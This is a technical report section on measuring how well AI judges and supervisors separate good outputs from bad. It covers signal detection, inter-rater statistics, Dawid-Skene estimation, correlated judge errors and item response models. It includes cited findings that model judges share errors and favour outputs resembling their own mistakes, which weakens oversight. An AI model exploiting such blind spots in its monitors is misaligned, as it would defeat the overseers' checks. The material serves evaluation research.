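Independence is the harder of these conditions to meet. Suppose half of the outputs are polished and half are rough, and polish is unrelated to quality. Two supervisors each accept 90% of polished outputs and 10% of rough ones. Their kappa is 0.64, well above the 0.46 for two supervisors like A. But each accepts half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, so their d' is 0. Passonneau and Carpenter give a more extreme case, in which two annotators choose between two labels, always pick the wrong one, and so agree perfectly.

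Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested consistency and validity separately. For consistency, they showed the judge two identical answers, which it should call a tie, so the test needs no answer key. They call a preference for either answer "dark current", after the small current that flows through a light sensor when no light reaches it. For validity, they showed the judge the same answer next to one of similar length that a benchmark, RewardBench 2, marks as worse.

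The main study used 102 tasks, 17 from each of six categories, and gave two Qwen models either neutral or strict instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer | Declared a tie | Chose the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% | under 1% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% | 1% | 11% |
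| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% | 7% | 14% |

All four combinations scored perfectly on consistency, but their ability to pick the better answer varied widely. With strict instructions, neither model met the researchers' standard for usefulness, a lower confidence bound of at least 75% on correct choices. Qwen3.6 missed it by half a percentage point. A judge that called every pair a tie would also have passed the consistency test.

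Qwen2.5's extra ties look mostly like a change in strictness. When it chose, it was right 88% of the time under strict instructions and 83% under neutral ones. Qwen3.6 made more wrong choices as well as more ties. Usami and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether either model's resolution changed.

Averages also hid important differences. In a preliminary study, Llama-3.1-8B preferred one of two identical texts in 80 of 120 trials. All 80 involved empty or whitespace-only texts, and it called a tie on all 40 pairs of real text. In a later study of 485 tasks, a Qwen3.5 model with strict instructions never preferred one of two identical answers. It chose the better answer 80% of the time, but only 38% of the time on tasks about following precise instructions.

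### Reliability of the judge or of the test set

Some reliability statistics need only one judge, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they can describe the test set better than they describe the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which items each answer satisfied, and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers.

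One of the statistics was KR-20, which is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A KR-20 of 0.52 is therefore not evidence of a poor judge here, since a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

Like kappa, KR-20 depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, it rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%. A judge that was wrong 10% of the time had a KR-20 of 0.451, about the same as one that was wrong 20% of the time on a more varied set (0.457).

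Claude's errors tended to cluster within the same answers and questions. This raised the average KR-20 to 0.52, from the 0.47 it would have been if the errors had been independent, because repeated errors on one answer look like a real difference between answers.

Zhu tested two other statistics that people might mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five items, Claude made the correct decision on 93% of answers. The dependability index was 0.60 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. Both were slightly lower for error-free verdicts, at 0.54 and 0.78.

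Scoring the judge, Claude, against the answer key is much more informative. Claude accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that answers did not satisfy and rejected only 0.1% of those they did. Its d' was roughly 4.3 and its c about −0.9, so it distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied items well but leaned toward accepting. Zhu also found that five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Claude's 85 errors, and a developer could rewrite those five.

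### Estimating error rates without an answer key

With three or more raters, it is sometimes possible to estimate each one's error rates from their verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method for patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. For accept-or-reject verdicts it works like this:

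1. Guess which outputs are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and use them to calculate the base rate and each rater's true and false acceptance rates.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, as in this example from Passonneau and Carpenter. Suppose 20% of outputs are good. The first rater accepts 75% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, the second accepts 65% and 30%, and the third accepts 90% and 20%. Suppose the first two accept an output and the third rejects it. Multiplying the base rate by the probability of each verdict gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 if the output is good, and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 if it is bad. The probability that it is good is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though the majority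 accepted it.

The raters' verdicts can reveal who is most accurate because, if errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' verdicts equals the product of their correlations with the truth. Suppose raters 1 and 2 correlate at 0.48, raters 1 and 3 at 0.40, and raters 2 and 3 at 0.30. Rater 1's squared correlation with the truth is then 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the correlation is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for rater 2 and 0.5 for rater 3. With only two raters, there is one correlation, which is not enough to calculate each rater's correlation with the truth.

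The method has to assume that most raters do better than chance, because the verdicts would look the same if every "good" were really "bad", and vice versa, and the raters were usually wrong. It also needs a lot of data when raters give scores. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, points out that a five-point scale requires estimating a five-by-five table of probabilities for each rater, and a few hundred outputs provide only a few observations for each entry.

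### Errors that every rater shares

More data cannot fix the problem when supervisors' errors are not independent. Suppose three supervisors judge 1,000 outputs, of which 500 are good, 400 have visible flaws and 100 have a flaw that none of the supervisors can see. Each supervisor accepts 84% of the good outputs, 16% of those with visible flaws and 84% of those with the hidden flaw. Within each group, the supervisors' errors are independent.

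In this example, 50% of the outputs are good, and the supervisors accept 30% of the bad ones and each have a d' of 1.53. The Dawid-Skene method will instead estimate that 60% are good and that each supervisor has a d' of 1.99. The mistake can't be detected from the verdicts, because 600 good outputs and 400 bad ones would produce exactly the same pattern. Adding more outputs or more supervisors with the same blind spot would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

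Supervisors tend to make the same errors when some outputs are harder to judge than others, even if no flaw is completely invisible. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators labeling names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

Methods that assume judges are independent can go wrong even with an unlimited number of judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove this for a case in which every judge does better than chance. On one kind of output, the judges sometimes reach the wrong verdict together, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. With enough judges, the best possible method would make almost no errors because it could use the strength of their agreement, but it would need the right model of how the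 judges depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their models of dependence did better than the classical methods on three real datasets.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a more cautious method, which replaces a single estimate with every combination of error rates that is logically possible given the judges' answers, including those with correlated errors. For example, if two supervisors disagree on 20% of outputs, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. They could also both be wrong about any of the other 80%, so this kind of reasoning can prove that supervisors are bad but not that they are good.

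### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard dataset, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

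*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The study measured similarity across 130 models with CAPA, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy and uses the probabilities they give to each answer. It compared models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and similarity was higher among the more accurate models.

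Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). A supervisor that shares misconceptions with the generator is likely to accept outputs that contain them.

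Two studies from 2026 directly measured shared errors among judges. They report the result as the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the actual judges' average. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
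| Ten judges (five small open models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% under independence.

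Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method on these verdicts. Its labels were 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than a majority vote at 72.0%. On a second dataset it did slightly better than the majority vote, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

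The other two rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which used pairs of answers from a RewardBench dataset. The three frontier judges were 91–93% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies did not help much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. A mix of strong and weak judges may therefore fit the Dawid-Skene method's assumption of independent errors better than a panel of the best models does.

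Ignoring these correlations can change a study's conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of answers. In 28% of the samples, the preference was significant when each vote counted as separate evidence but not when each pair counted once.

Comparing judges with an answer key can also expose shared errors. If two judges' errors are independent, their verdicts cannot correlate more strongly with each other than with the truth, because the correlation between them is the product of each judge's correlation with the truth, and neither can exceed 1. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge called a decision model, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all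 of one decision model's confident errors. Noisy human labels could produce part of this pattern, and the study lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

### Adding a few trusted labels

A small answer key lets researchers estimate error rates without assuming that judges are independent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many more verdicts from one judge to estimate how often a model's outputs are bad. The paper counts a bad output as the positive case, but the rates in this report are for accepting outputs.

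The first step is to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's two acceptance rates from the outputs that people have labeled. For example, if the judge accepted 8 of 50 bad outputs, the method's default 75% range for its false acceptance rate is about 11% to 23%. The second step is to find the base rate and the two acceptance rates that make all the data most probable, while keeping the acceptance rates within their ranges. The ranges stop a small sample from producing implausible estimates, but a range that misses the true rate introduces bias.

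In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates within each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

However, the judge's verdicts cannot replace many human labels. Shen and colleagues' formulas imply that, without the ranges, even unlimited verdicts multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For a given judge, ρ² equals the kappa between two independent supervisors who both have that judge's rates. A's verdicts therefore increase the effective number of labels by at most 86% when half the outputs are good, and by at most 16% when 95% are good. Kappa's dependence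 on the base rate is a flaw when kappa is used to measure resolution, but it is appropriate here because A's verdicts are less useful when bad outputs are rare.

Trusted labels would also expose the hidden flaw in the example of 1,000 outputs. If someone correctly labeled a random sample of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, a supervisor would accept about 30 of the bad ones, almost twice as many as the Dawid-Skene method implies. The supervisor's measured d' would be about 1.53 ± 0.39, which excludes 1.99. But the labeler must be able to see the flaw. Planting errors avoids that problem only for the kinds of error the researcher has thought of.

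## The latent-quality view: item-response discrimination parameters

Because d' depends on the outputs as well as the supervisor, it falls when a generator's mistakes become subtler. Item response theory (IRT) is meant to separate the two influences. It places every output on a continuous quality scale and estimates how steeply each supervisor's acceptance rate rises along that scale.

Item response theory comes from school testing, which has a similar problem. A score of 80% on an easy exam may show less ability than 60% on a hard one. The theory assigns an ability to each student and properties to each question, and estimates them together from the grid of right and wrong answers. To study supervision, researchers treat outputs as the students and supervisors as the questions.

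| School test | Supervision |
|---|---|
| Student | Output |
| Student's ability | Output's quality |
| Question | Supervisor |
| Right answer | Acceptance |
| Difficulty of the question | Strictness of the supervisor |
| How sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones | Resolution of the supervisor |

### Slopes and thresholds

The two-parameter model gives the probability that a supervisor accepts an output:

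P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − t)))

Here θ (theta) is the output's quality. The threshold t is the quality at which the supervisor accepts half the time. The discrimination parameter a, also called the slope, sets how quickly acceptance rises around that point. These are the acceptance rates for three supervisors:

| Quality of output | Slope 3, threshold 0 | Slope 1, threshold 0 | Slope 3, threshold 1 |
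|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 27% | under 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | over 99% | 88% | 95% |

The supervisor with a slope of 1 accepts many poor outputs and rejects many good ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 makes a supervisor stricter but does not change the shape of its curve.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive this curve from a model much like that of signal detection theory, in which the supervisor's impression is the output's quality plus random noise. The slope is the inverse of the noise's scale, so halving the noise doubles the slope. The formula assumes the noise has a logistic distribution, which has nearly the same shape as a bell curve and is easier to calculate with.

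For ratings, Fumiko Samejima's graded response model of 1969 keeps one slope per rater but adds a threshold for each step up the scale:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − t_k)))

Suppose a supervisor rates outputs from 1 to 5, with a slope of 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. An output of quality 0 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 3 and a 27% chance of getting at least a 4, so it has a 46% chance of getting exactly a 3. A lenient supervisor has lower thresholds, and one that avoids extreme ratings has its outer thresholds far apart.

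The quality scale has no natural unit, because doubling every quality and threshold and halving every slope would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the unit by assuming that the qualities in a set of outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A supervisor with a slope of 1 would then appear to have a slope of 0.5 in a set whose outputs vary half as much in quality. Comparing slopes from two sets requires some outputs or supervisors that appear in both.

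### From slope to d'

The link to d' is easiest to see with bell-curve noise. The model then becomes P(accept) = Φ(aθ − b), where b is the slope times the threshold. Suppose all good outputs have quality θ_good and all bad ones have quality θ_bad. Applying z to the two acceptance rates gives:

z(true acceptance rate) = aθ_good − b

z(false acceptance rate) = aθ_bad − b

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels b, which leaves:

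d' = a(θ_good − θ_bad)

d' is the supervisor's slope, a, multiplied by the gap in quality between good and bad outputs. Strictness, b, affects only c, which equals b − a(θ_good + θ_bad)/2. Slopes from the logistic formula are about 1.7 times as large as bell-curve slopes, so they need to be divided by 1.7 before calculating d'.

If the good and bad outputs in the earlier examples are 2 units apart, the bell-curve slope is about 1.0 for supervisor A (d' = 1.99) and 1.41 for supervisor B (d' = 2.82). If a better generator halves the gap, their d' values fall to about 1.0 and 1.41, but their slopes stay the same. The ratio of the slopes equals the ratio of the d' values, so squaring it gives the same efficiency of 0.50.

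Real outputs vary in quality within each group. If the qualities of both good and bad outputs follow bell curves with standard deviation s, this variation adds to the supervisor's noise:

d' = a(θ_good − θ_bad) / √(1 + a²s²)

Here θ_good and θ_bad are the averages of the two groups. If s is 0.5, A's d' falls from 1.99 to 1.78 and B's from 2.82 to 2.30. B loses more because its noise is smaller relative to the variation in quality. If good outputs vary more in quality than bad ones, the two distributions of impressions will have unequal widths.

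### Rasch models measure strictness

The best-known item response model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives every question the same slope. The many-facet Rasch model adds the severity of the rater:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − difficulty − severity)))

In this model, difficulty is a property of the task or criterion. Because every rater has the same slope, the model can estimate how strict each supervisor is but not how well each one tells good outputs from bad. If two supervisors judge the same outputs and each accept half, one by reading carefully and the other by flipping a coin, the model gives both the same severity. Large gaps between the coin-flipper's verdicts and the model's predictions may reveal a problem, but the model has no parameter that measures it.

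Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, simulated 20 raters whose slopes ranged from 0.05 to 1. A Rasch-type model estimated the raters' severity almost perfectly, but it treated the poor raters' noise as evidence about the students, so its ability estimates were too close together. On average, it estimated the best student's ability as 0.62 when the true value was 2.74, and the weakest student's as −0.50 when the true value was −1.90. A model that estimated a slope for each rater was off by only 0.15 and 0.03 for these two students.

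Severity can still be worth measuring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to scores from 12 language models on 977 Portuguese essays, each marked out of 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. These judges seem to have differed much more in strictness than in resolution, though the correlations were needed to show that their resolution was similar. Calibrating the judges against human-scored essays removed the differences in strictness but not the disagreements about particular essays.

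*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) describes generalized versions that do not assume that raters are equally consistent. In the model it proposes, the logarithm of the slope is the sum of a criterion term and a rater term. The slope can also change as a rater works through a sequence, which allows for fatigue or learning. A developer could use such a model to check whether human reviewers become less discerning late in a shift, or only stricter.

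### A signal detection rater inside an item-response model

A developer often wants to know how good a generator is, not only how good each output is. The generator then corresponds to the student, and each output to one of the student's essays. Many-facet models have a problem when several supervisors judge the same output. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* that these models treat every rating as separate evidence about the student, even when several ratings concern the same essay.

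Suppose five supervisors each judge the same ten outputs, and the generator's true success rate is 50%. Even if every verdict is correct, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, because there are only ten outputs. Treating the 50 verdicts as independent would understate it as 7 points.

*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) avoids this mistake by using a model with two levels. On the upper level, an item response model links the student's ability to an "ideal rating" for each essay, the rating the essay deserves. On the lower level, each rater reports the ideal rating with some bias and noise. Extra raters make the ideal ratings more certain, but only extra essays can reduce the uncertainty about the student's ability that comes from having few essays.

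DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, put a signal detection model on the lower level, and DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson (2011), in *A Hierarchical Rater Model for Constructed Responses*, presented this version in a journal article. In the logistic form that Molenaar and colleagues give, the log-odds that a rater gives a rating of at least k are:

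λξ − τ_k

Here ξ is the ideal rating, λ is the rater's detection parameter and the τ_k are the rater's criteria. If the ideal rating is 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, the log-odds are λ higher for a good output than for a bad one. So λ is d' in logistic units, and dividing it by 1.7 gives approximately the usual d'. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the lower level describes each supervisor by the same two acceptance rates as the Dawid-Skene method, rewritten as a sensitivity and a criterion. Like that method, it also assumes that supervisors' errors are independent given the ideal rating.

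### Verdicts are most informative near the threshold

The slope describes how noisy a supervisor's impressions are, but a developer may see only the verdicts. The supervisor with a slope of 3 and a threshold of 1 accepts 50% of outputs with a quality of 1 and 95% of those with a quality of 2. But it rejects nearly everything with a quality of 0 or −1, so a developer can hardly use its verdicts to tell those two levels apart, even though its impressions separate them as well as they separate 1 from 2.

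Wang and colleagues built a "capability index" on this observation. At each level of quality, the index is the steepness of the rater's acceptance curve, which peaks at the rater's own threshold. Averaging the steepness over all students, and dividing by the best possible average, gives a single number with a maximum of 1. With bell-curve noise and abilities that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the result is:

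capability = ρ × exp(−(1 − ρ²)b²/2), where ρ = a/√(1 + a²)

A rater with a slope of 1 has a capability of 0.71 if its threshold is at the average ability, but only 0.40 if the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations higher. The stricter rater has the same resolution, but most students are too far below its threshold for its verdicts to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues applied the index, using a logistic model, to four raters' marks for essays by 363 students. On essays about family, rater AM had the steepest slope in the study (1.00 on a relative scale, against 0.71 for rater BE). But AM was so lenient that AM's capability was lower than BE's (0.76 against 0.82). They suggest that AM could improve by becoming stricter. They also correlated two sets of ratings with the students' abilities, and the set with the higher capability mostly had higher correlations. This is weak support for the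 index, because the abilities were estimated from the same raters' marks.

Capability mixes resolution with strictness, so it cannot replace d' or the slope. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the hierarchical rater model, capability equals the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. This difference is 0.68 for both supervisor A (0.84 − 0.16) and supervisor B (0.99 − 0.31), so capability doesn't show B's advantage, and neither does accuracy on a balanced set. Capability is more useful for deciding which supervisor should judge which outputs. A strict supervisor is best for choosing among strong outputs, and a lenient one is best for screening out the worst.

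Ratings with several levels reduce the problem because they place thresholds at several points along the quality scale. Choi and colleagues tried different rating scales for how natural a chatbot's replies sounded. They measured marginal reliability, the share of variance in the estimated qualities that is not estimation error. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across seven models on a three-point scale, and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it.

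### Quality or consensus

The main objection to this approach is that the models estimate quality from the supervisors' verdicts themselves, so the latent scale measures whatever those verdicts have in common, which might not be quality.

Suppose three supervisors respond to polish and a fourth responds to quality, and that polish and quality are unrelated. Each supervisor's impressions correlate at 0.8 with the property it responds to. The first three then correlate with one another at 0.64 and with the fourth at 0, so the model's "quality" scale will measure polish. With normally distributed noise, a correlation of r with the scale corresponds to a slope of r/√(1 − r²), so the model will give the first three supervisors a slope of 1.33 and the fourth a slope of 0. Against true quality, the first three would have a slope of 0 and the fourth a slope of 1.33. A developer who kept the supervisors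 with the steepest slopes would therefore discard the only one that responds to quality.

When the test questions are versions of one judge, the scale measures what that judge responds to consistently. Choi and colleagues gave each model every rating task in four wordings: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They fitted a graded response model in which each wording had its own slope and thresholds, while all four shared an estimate of each output's quality. They argue that this estimate reflects the output and not the quirks of one prompt. That is reasonable for errors that depend on the wording, but the estimate still includes errors the judge makes under every wording, so a judge that scored outputs by length would have steep slopes on this test.

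Their results show that ratings can be highly reliable but have little validity. When the models rated AI-generated images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than on many of the text tasks. But the models' ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings, compared with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 on text. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models may have evaluated different aspects of the images than people did. The models did fail the study's other consistency check on images, because changing the prompt altered how widely the estimated qualities varied within each rating. That check would have revealed a problem here, but a judge with a stable bias could pass both checks.

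### Two panels, two scales

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, estimated separate scales for people and language models by fitting a separate many-facet Rasch model to each group's ratings. Eight people and 17 open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters had rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

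The models' scale was more reliable than the human scale (0.95 against 0.86), but the two correlated at only 0.37. Correcting for unreliability with Spearman's formula raises this to just 0.41, so noise explains little of the difference between the scales. A judge whose impressions correlate at 0.9 with the models' scale has a slope of about 2.1 on that scale. If whatever else shapes those impressions is unrelated to the human scale, their correlation with the human scale would be only about 0.37 (0.9 × 0.41), which corresponds to a slope of 0.4.

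The rank correlation between the human and model scales rose from 0.37 with the full panels to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues used only the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters. A panel of stronger judges may therefore come closer to the intended scale, though the human experts' scale is itself only a consensus.

The researchers also asked whether people and models have trouble with the same cases. They defined "residual hardness" as the average gap between the actual ratings and those the Rasch model predicted. Across 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, human and model hardness correlated at only 0.15. The researchers called a case hard if its hardness was above the median for that group of raters. The groups differed most on factual consistency and coherence:

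| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer should not assume that people would struggle with the same cases as models. But residual hardness also reflects factors other than difficulty. The model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria, so a fluent but inaccurate summary will have large residuals even if every rater judges it correctly. The model also gives all raters the same slope, so differences in their resolution affect the residuals too. Cong and colleagues therefore treat hardness as a diagnostic and not as a property of the summary.

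### Estimating which verdicts to trust

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each judge its own slope and say outright that their scale is the panel's consensus and not the truth. Their judges choose between two answers, A and B. The model is:

log-odds that the judge prefers A = a_j × q_i + b_j + effects of the testing conditions + noise

Here q_i is the panel's underlying preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to that preference, and b_j is the judge's general leaning toward A. The testing conditions include swapping the order of the answers and changing the grading instructions.

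The aim is to predict when the majority verdict is wrong, without using an answer key. The method looks for three warning signs:

- The panel has no clear preference.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence does not match what the other judges' responses predict.
- The model predicts that a change in testing conditions would shift the judges' preferences.

The researchers converted each sign into a percentile and combined the percentiles into one risk score. They used answer keys only afterwards, to check how often the majority was wrong on the half of the items with the lowest risk scores.

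| Benchmark | Task | Judges | Majority wrong, all items | Majority wrong, lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which reply people prefer | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| HaluEval | Detecting made-up content | 6 | 19% | 8% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| LLMBar | Following instructions | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | Following prompts | 5 | 21% | 16% |

The consensus scale helps find doubtful verdicts, but most of the benefit does not require slopes. On average, the majority was wrong on 27% of all items and on 14.7% of those in the lowest-risk half. Ranking items by how close the panel's average probability was to 50% would have given 17.4%.

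Ba and colleagues also tested the method on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, and it ranked errors better than the alternatives did. In one Chatbot Arena case, all the judges preferred the wrong answer, but the item got a very high risk score because the model predicted unusual sensitivity to the testing conditions. The method can therefore catch a shared error that is sensitive to those conditions, but all three warning signs may be absent if every judge firmly holds the same misconception.

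### Anchoring the scale

Anchoring the scale with an answer key addresses the objection. The simplest method is to set the quality of labeled outputs to 0 if they are bad and 1 if they are good, then estimate each supervisor's slope from its verdicts on them. Because good and bad outputs are now 1 unit apart, each slope equals the supervisor's d' on the labeled outputs if the noise is normally distributed. Item response theory adds nothing to signal detection theory for those outputs, but it lets researchers use the anchored supervisors' verdicts to place unlabeled outputs on the same scale. It also lets them compare supervisors who judged different but overlapping sets.

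Researchers can also use an answer key to test a scale they have already estimated, by comparing the average estimated quality of outputs known to be good with that of outputs known to be bad. With 50 of each, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.2 if the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In the example of the three supervisors who respond to polish, the difference would be close to zero, which would show that the scale does not measure quality.

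Planted errors of known size make a better anchor, because they test whether d' grows in proportion to the gap in quality. In the teaching-video study by Dong and colleagues, reviewers' d' was about 0.73 for scores that were wrong by two points, 1.05 for three points and 1.41 for four points, which is 0.36, 0.35 and 0.35 per point of error. The formula predicts a constant slope, but with only 26 planted errors, such close agreement is partly luck. If the slope also holds for one-point errors, these reviewers would catch only about 18% of them while rejecting 10% of correct scores.

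Like a single d', an anchored slope blends different kinds of error. If a new generator makes a different mix of errors, the developer has to re-estimate the slopes with new labels.

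## The case that resolution limits what oversight can reach

If a supervisor gives a good output and a bad output the same score, a developer who sees only the scores has no way to favor the good one. The argument that resolution limits oversight rests on this. Whether the developer uses scores to pick the best of several outputs or to reward a model in training, they can select only for differences that the supervisor detects.

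Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are good, and a judge gives its top score to 60% of the good outputs and 12% of the bad ones. Of every 1,000 outputs, 180 good ones and 84 bad ones get the top score, so if a developer keeps only these, about 68% of them will be good. If outputs with lower scores are less likely to be good, no rule based on the scores can do better. Generating a million outputs instead of a thousand yields more outputs with the top score, but the same share of them will be good.

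### The accuracy of accepted outputs

The same calculation works for any supervisor that accepts or rejects. Let π be the base rate, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate. A random output is both good and accepted with probability Tπ, and both bad and accepted with probability F(1 − π). In rejection sampling, the developer draws outputs until the supervisor accepts one, so the chance that the chosen output is good is:

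accuracy = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

The average number of draws is 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)). The table shows both numbers for supervisors A and B when 30% of outputs are good.

| Supervisor | T | F | T/F | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 69% | 2.7 |
| B, original line | 99% | 31% | 3.2 | 58% | 1.9 |
| B, line at the midpoint (c = 0) | 92% | 8% | 11.6 | 83% | 3.0 |

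Moving B's line turns the worst result of the three into the best. Selection multiplies the odds that an output is good by T/F. The odds before selection are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A multiplies them by 5.25, which raises them to 2.25, a probability of 69%. The difference T − F is the same for A and B at their original settings, so it can't explain why their results differ.

### The limit of stricter selection

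Supervisor A could also become stricter. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how far strictness can take a supervisor in rejection sampling and in best-of-N, in which the developer draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It proves that for any one question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the base rate and the supervisor's ROC curve.

As a supervisor gets stricter, it moves along its ROC curve towards the bottom left corner, where T and F are both zero, and T/F approaches the slope of the curve at that corner. If the slope is 5 and the base rate is 30%, accuracy approaches 5 × 0.3 / (5 × 0.3 + 0.7), or 68%. The judge at the start of this section has this slope, because 60% divided by 12% is 5. Accuracy can approach 100% only if the curve is vertical at the corner. This can happen when some good outputs get scores that no bad output gets.

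Best-of-N has the same limit, but the whole curve affects how it gets there. The formula follows from asking how a bad output could win. Each of the N outputs is bad with probability 1 − π. A bad output wins if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower. If a share F of bad outputs score above it, the chance that any one other output scores lower is

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))

where T(F) is the height of the ROC curve at F. A random bad output is equally likely to have any value of F between 0 and 1, so averaging over F gives:

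accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − π) × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

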